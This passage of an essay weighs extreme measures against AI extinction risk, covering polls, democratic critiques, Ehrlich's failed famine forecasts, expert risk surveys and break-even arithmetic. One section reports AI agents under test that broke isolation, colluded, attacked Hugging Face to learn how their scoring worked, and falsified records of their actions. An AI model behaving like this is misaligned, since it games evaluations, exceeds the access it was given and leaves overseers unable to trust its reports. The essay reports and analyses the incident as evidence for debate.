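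No pollster seems to have asked the public about bombing data centers. The closest question is from a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors a more cautious approach to AI. Time reported that 50 percent of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, but this does not show how many of them would support force. YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military* (2026), a survey of 1,104 adult citizens, suggests little enthusiasm for it, with 47 percent wanting to spend less on military action abroad and 19 percent wanting to spend more. Opinions might change in a crisis, but even unanimous American support for a strike would not amount to consent from the people living near the target.

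Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and about four in ten trusted neither party with it. If a president claimed emergency powers on the grounds that the public wanted AI to slow down, many of the people he cited would not trust him to use those powers.

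### Who speaks for humanity

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that a small and unusual group has too much influence over what counts as a danger to humanity and what to do about it. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the time at the Oxford institute Bostrom ran. They criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that technology should transform human beings into something better, that the best future contains the most total well-being, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. On this view, a billion peaceful years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe.

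Cremer and Kemp think most people would reject that conclusion, though they admit that surveys on such questions are scarce. They also point to the field's dependence on a few rich donors. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on possible risks from AI.

Cremer and Kemp worry that people with unusual values will recommend dangerous measures to everyone else. Bostrom wrote about preemptive strikes in 2002, two decades before Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. He argued that if a country decided to develop a technology that could destroy the biosphere, others should treat the decision itself as an act of aggression. Cremer and Kemp also reject the defense that Bostrom's surveillance scenario was pure speculation, since he published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk. This shows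 that he wanted a wide audience, but his argument for surveillance is still conditional. Their more practical objection is that armed forces, powerful states and large technology companies create most of the dangerous technology and would also control the cameras.

Their remedy is to submit proposals for reducing existential risk to assemblies of ordinary citizens and wait for approval. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes than like-minded experts, and that voters are unlikely to accept a plan that might kill them.

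One reply is that people can fear extinction without holding techno-utopian values. Yudkowsky and Scher's team both warn that AI could kill people who are alive now, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to prevent that. They also complain that researchers dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly. Their criticism therefore applies much more to surveillance and preemptive strikes than to a treaty that has public support.

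Their confidence in large groups is also questionable. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If each person's chance is 45 percent, that figure falls to about 16 percent. Whether an assembly improves the decision depends on what its members learn before they vote. The American sterilization laws are also a warning that voters may approve a measure that harms only other people. Choosing members by lottery and letting the people at risk speak to them would help, but would not guarantee a fair result.

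An assembly could not respond to an emergency within hours, but a halt lasting decades would leave time to convene one. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, discussed climate change before the UN summit in Glasgow, although governments had no duty to follow its advice. A similar assembly on AI, with 1,000 seats allocated by population, would have about 177 Indian members, 172 Chinese and 41 American. The United States and China would probably refuse to let it overrule them, but they might agree to consult it before extending the halt or lowering the limits on chips, and to explain publicly any decision to ignore its advice.

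## The evidence compared

Anyone considering an extraordinary measure has to judge how likely the catastrophe is and whether the measure would prevent it. In the 1960s governments had censuses and harvest figures, and many experts still got the answer wrong. People who worry about AI have less evidence, since nobody has built a superintelligence.

### The famine forecasts and the harvests

Ehrlich did have data. World population was growing by about 2 percent a year, fast enough to double every 35 years. After the monsoon failed in India, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reported that the world had produced no more food in 1965–66 than the year before, while its population had grown by about 70 million. Other writers drew the same conclusion. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, argued that the United States should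 stop sending food to countries it could not save, including India.

The mass starvation that Ehrlich expected in the 1970s did not happen. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million, but a worldwide food shortage did not cause them. The economist Amartya Sen later found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, its famine year, than in the years just before and after. Floods had put farm laborers out of work, and they could not afford rice.

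Population kept growing, as Ehrlich said it would, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion. Farmers kept up by raising the average grain yield from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare in the early 1960s to more than 4 tonnes now. Over the same period, the average number of children per woman fell from about five to fewer than 2.3, and most countries brought it down without compulsion.

Some of this was visible when *The Population Bomb* came out in May 1968. Two months earlier William Gaud, the head of the American foreign aid agency, had described record harvests in Asia as a "green revolution" in a speech. Indian farmers harvested 16.5 million tonnes of wheat that spring, about a third more than their previous record. Ehrlich wrote in the book that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would feed itself by 1971. Indian farmers harvested nearly 24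 million tonnes of wheat that year.

Ehrlich also had critics to read. The Danish economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that growing populations push farmers to get more from their land. The American demographer Donald Bogue wrote in "The End of the Population Explosion" (1967) that birth rates had begun to fall and that population growth would be close to zero by 2000. Bogue was too optimistic, since the population was still growing by more than 1 percent a year in 2000, but he was right that growth would slow. Even Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, said when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 that the wheat had bought the world only about thirty years. A careful reader in 1968 could reasonably have worried about hunger later in the century, but the evidence did not support Ehrlich's certainty about the 1970s.

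### Defending Ehrlich in expectation

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote a dialogue about this history, *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, on Astral Codex Ten. In its footnotes, a character named Coria claims that "in expectation, Paul Ehrlich did nothing wrong". Judging an act in expectation means judging it by the outcomes that seemed possible beforehand and how likely each seemed. Coria says that someone who hugs a friend and sets off a hidden aneurysm has not acted wrongly, even though the hug turned out badly.

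Coria argues that Ehrlich extended the trends of his time, and that most forecasters didn't think anything like the Green Revolution was possible. If Ehrlich had been right, Coria says, mass sterilization would have been the only way to save the world. Coria adds that Ehrlich put his case to governments instead of acting on his own. Another character objects that this reasoning could justify anything. Coria cheerfully agrees, and applies the same defense to the supporters of eugenics who had Americans sterilized.

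Even for someone who accepts this way of judging, the defense fails on the facts. The new wheat was already in the fields, so Ehrlich could have known about it. Sterilization would also have worked too slowly to prevent a famine in the 1970s. Anyone who defends a drastic measure by its expected results has to show that it would have worked if the forecast had been true, and Coria assumes this. India's government carried out the worst of its program while its opponents were in jail.

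Alexander says he does not agree with Coria's conclusion that Ehrlich was merely mistaken, but the argument bothers him. Governments tax people, quarantine them and take their property for the public good. He finds it hard to say why they may do those things but never anything worse, unless one rejects nearly all government. Part of the answer may be that governments can reverse such measures, for example by ending a quarantine or returning property.

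### What theory can establish about extinction

The case that AI will kill everyone began as a theoretical argument. Kraus thinks it leaves open how hard it is to align an AI with its makers' goals, whether a misaligned superintelligence would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what people would do before one existed.

Suppose that extinction requires the pessimistic answer to all three questions and that the answers are independent. Someone who gives each pessimistic answer a 50 percent chance should put the risk of extinction at 12.5 percent, and someone who gives each a 20 percent chance should put it at 0.8 percent. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying because of AI. To reach that number, Yudkowsky would have to be about 99.8 percent sure of each pessimistic answer.

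Predicting extinction also requires more support than predicting catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster could kill billions without ending the species, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors. If 99.9 percent of people died, 8 million would be left, which by common estimates is about how many people lived on Earth before farming. The paper adds that extinction could happen without civilization collapsing first, for example if an AI killed everyone at nearly the same time.

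An engineered plague is the usual example. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says he can easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that one wrong step ruins such work, and that drug design would be easy if this were not so.

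Larsen could answer that a superintelligence would get the steps right, but the same answer could be used to dismiss any practical obstacle. This is the sceptics' best argument against the theory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they do not turn into religious ones. She is right that nobody can safely test the whole prediction, but researchers can test parts of it, such as whether training produces goals that developers did not want and how much current systems help people with laboratory work.

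The analogies are inconclusive too. Yudkowsky compares fighting a superintelligence to playing chess against a computer. Pessimists Archive objects that a chess program can practice against itself millions of times, but nobody can rehearse taking over the world. A reader replied that this difference explains why computers mastered chess first, but gives no reason to think they will never master messier problems.

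### Asking the experts

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main results, and Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* adds how widely the answers varied.

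The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on the same subject in 2022. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as near 3 percent, which was the median among the AI specialists. The median among the "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, was far lower.

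Two smaller studies help interpret these numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled the audience at a Harvard event, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 chatbots and similar systems AI Impacts' question.

| Who answered | How they came to answer | Median risk | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 15% of those invited replied | 5% | From 0% to 100%, mean 16.2% |
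| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% of those invited replied | 10% | Middle half from 1% to 25%, mean 18.3% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Recruited for a panel | 3% | |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Recruited for a panel | 0.38% | |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Chose to attend | Between 40% and 60% | Mean 50.5% |
| 241 language models | Not a sample of people | 10% | Middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |

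The rows do not all measure the same outcome. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a researcher who expected people to survive under machine control could still give a high figure. The tournament asked only about extinction by 2100, and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest survey and received 2,052 replies, of which it analyzed 1,580. About 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from about 5 percent to about 95 percent, depending on how those who did not reply would have answered.

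The truth is probably much nearer to the survey's result than to either extreme. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the invitations did not mention risk and that about 95 percent of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 percent, as everybody else. So the result did not come from worried researchers answering in greater numbers. But a sceptic can use the same fact to argue that many of the answers are first impressions, and Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates.

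The wording of a question also makes a large difference. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. People with a settled model of the future would not give answers 56 years apart. Wording has a smaller effect on answers about risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

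Agreement can also be misleading when estimates share a source. The language models agreed with each other much more closely than the researchers did, but they had probably learned their answer from text that included the earlier surveys. People can copy a number in the same way. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton then called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Shendruk argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that such a number sounds scientific although no data support it.

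The superforecasters' low figure deserves some caution too. In the tournament, their median forecast for when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' larger error weakens the case for trusting them over the specialists on extinction, though it does not prove their extinction forecast wrong.

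Some widely reported surveys ask about catastrophe rather than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over five years, and the experts gave 18 of these at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

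The surveys are useful only for refuting the claim that just a few eccentrics in the field worry about disaster. They do not measure the risk, and Hanania reasonably reads the spread of answers as a sign that the field cannot agree. The answers may also depend on what respondents expect governments to do. One of Hanania's readers notes that some optimists may give low estimates because they expect a ban or strict regulation, in which case those estimates would be no reason to do without either.

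### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The behavior of existing systems is better documented. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

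OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible, and they began looking for ways to fool the software that scored them. About 700 joined the attack. The Decoder had reported, from OpenAI's early account, that the agents broke in to steal the answers, but METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scoring worked.

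The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful falsifications.

METR's account has limits. The investigators concentrated on a single week and did not examine earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's plans to prevent another one. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but METR says it disclosed in the report any other removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

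The incident is direct evidence for one part of the theoretical argument. Training that rewards success produced systems that pursued success by forbidden means, cooperated with each other and tried to hide what they had done. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The incident is not evidence that the agents wanted to harm people or could have defeated anyone who tried to stop them.

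A sceptic would describe the incident as a security failure. OpenAI told its agents to hack software, gave some of them impossible tasks and isolated them badly, so they hacked software they weren't supposed to. They also misunderstood their situation, spending days trying to get around a check on their methods that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. Better tests and stronger isolation might prevent a repeat. Someone more worried would answer that these agents left records that investigators could read, and that a more capable system might not.

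The more surprising the incident would have been if AI were easy to control, the more it should change anyone's mind. Suppose it was twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one. Someone who had put the risk of extinction at 1 percent should then raise it to about 2 percent, and someone who had put it at 10 percent should raise it to about 18 percent. A sceptic who thinks such accidents were equally likely in both worlds should keep the same estimate.

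### A break-even example

The range of estimates matters because a measure that is reasonable at one level of risk can be disastrous at another. In an example with invented numbers, a measure would cut the extinction risk to 8 billion people by a tenth, for instance from 50 percent to 45 percent. It would also have a 1 percent chance of starting a war that killed 1 billion people.

The expected death toll from the war is 1 percent of 1 billion, or 10 million. If the extinction risk is 1 percent, the measure saves an expected 0.01 × 0.10 × 8 billion = 8 million lives, which is fewer than the war's expected deaths. If the risk is 50 percent, it saves an expected 400 million. Expected lives saved equal expected deaths at a risk of 1.25 percent.

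| Extinction risk without the measure | Expected lives saved if it works | After subtracting war deaths | Chance of working needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3 million | 7 million lost | Cannot break even |
| 1% | 8 million | 2 million lost | Cannot break even |
| 3% | 24 million | 14 million saved | 42% |
| 10% | 80 million | 70 million saved | 12.5% |
| 50% | 400 million | 390 million saved | 2.5% |

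The measure would not be justified under the superforecasters' median estimate, and would be justified under the specialists' only if it had a fairly good chance of working. Raising the assumed chance of war from 1 to 5 percent would raise the break-even risk from 1.25 to 6.25 percent.

If the measure does not work, it saves nobody and still causes 10 million expected deaths, whatever the extinction risk is. It could also increase that risk. Raising it by a tenth, from 50 percent to 55 percent, would add 400 million expected deaths to those from the war. People who fear extinction most therefore have the most to lose from a measure that makes things worse. The last column of the table makes drastic action look better than it should in this respect, because it is calculated as if a failed measure had no effect on the risk.

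Counting future generations would bring the break-even risk close to zero for a measure that worked, but it would not rescue one that failed.

None of the surveys provides evidence on whether the proposed measures would reduce the risk. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely a catastrophe is, but not whether airstrikes, sabotage or a treaty would make it less likely. The METR investigation doesn't cover what a ban would achieve either. The best evidence comes from comparable measures in the past, such as attacks on nuclear programs and inspections under arms treaties, and it is mixed.

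### Forecasts of doom that failed

Pessimists Archive would skip the calculation and give the forecasters no credit. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people accept that the reason for expecting the end was wrong. Ehrlich never accepted this, and according to Astral Codex Ten, he said in 2015 that his language would be even more apocalyptic if he wrote the book again.

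Brand's question is fair, but it is hard to answer when forecasters give no dates. Yudkowsky once came close to giving a date. Pessimists Archive quotes him as saying that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". Those children will reach kindergarten age in 2027 or 2028, but their survival would not refute him, because he gave them a fair chance of it.

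A long list of failed prophecies is still a reason to begin with a low estimate. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of success on the next try, after *n* failures and no successes, as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). The next forecast of doom would then have about a 4.5 percent chance of coming true after 20 failed ones, and about a 1 percent chance after 100, which is still close to the break-even point in the example above.

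The list of failed forecasts is weaker evidence about extinction than it seems. If any past forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to add it to the list, so anyone who looks back will find that all such forecasts failed, whether the danger was small or large. Forecasts of famine do not have this problem, because famines leave survivors who can record them.

The list also depends on who compiles it. Epidemiologists warned for years about a pandemic before COVID-19, and engineers warned about the levees in New Orleans before Katrina, but these warnings don't belong in a newsletter about false alarms. Other warnings look false because people acted on them. Scientists predicted severe damage to the ozone layer in the 1970s and 1980s, and governments avoided most of it by banning the chemicals responsible. This doesn't apply to Ehrlich's warning, because Borlaug had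 started work on wheat in Mexico in 1944, long before Ehrlich made it.

Ehrlich's mistake was to project the growth of the danger while giving too little weight to new wheat seeds, a remedy that was already spreading. Critics of Yudkowsky think he underrates AI safety research in the same way. But in 1968 anyone could look up how much wheat the new seeds produced, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of whether methods for controlling today's AI would work on a superintelligence.

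### How much proof to ask for

Courts demand more proof for harsher penalties. In a civil case over money, a plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than false, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone said it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means a court should convict only if the chance of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 percent.

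The same reasoning supports a higher standard for airstrikes than for inspections. Suppose, again with invented figures, that inspecting data centers removed 1 percent of the extinction risk and that the resulting delays led to 100,000 deaths. The expected number of lives saved would equal the number lost if the extinction risk were 0.125 percent, a tenth of the level needed in the earlier example. A government unsure whether the risk was 0.5 percent or 10 percent could therefore justify inspections at either figure, but airstrikes, which might start a war, only at 10 percent.

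Irreversible measures also leave a government unable to correct a mistake. It can withdraw inspectors, but it cannot bring back people who died in a war. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when better information is expected, keeping a choice open has a value of its own. That is a reason to try the reversible measure first, even if both look equally good on present evidence.

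Proponents reply that waiting may be irreversible too. Courts can let a guilty person go because society survives the mistake. If Yudkowsky is right, the first conclusive proof that a superintelligence is dangerous will be everyone's death, so requiring such proof means never acting. Kraus doubts much of the theory but writes that "uncertainty cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

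Governments have accepted a version of this reply for the environment. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that without a limit such as cost-effectiveness, a principle of precaution forbids everything, because precautions carry risks too. An attack on a nuclear-armed state's data center could cause irreversible damage, so a cautious government would need a reason to fear the data center more than the attack.

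The argument that proof would come too late applies only to proof of the danger. Anyone proposing a measure still has to show that it would work, and much of that evidence can be gathered without a catastrophe. Two governments could each hide small groups of chips in their own countries and see whether the other's inspectors found them. They could also test whether intelligence agencies can tell a training run from ordinary computing before either government threatened to bomb a data center.

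Testing a measure delays it, and how long a delay is justified depends on how close the danger is. If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year and the measure would remove a tenth of it, each year of delay adds 8 million expected deaths. If the risk is 0.01 percent a year, each year of delay adds 80,000, and a year of testing is much easier to justify.
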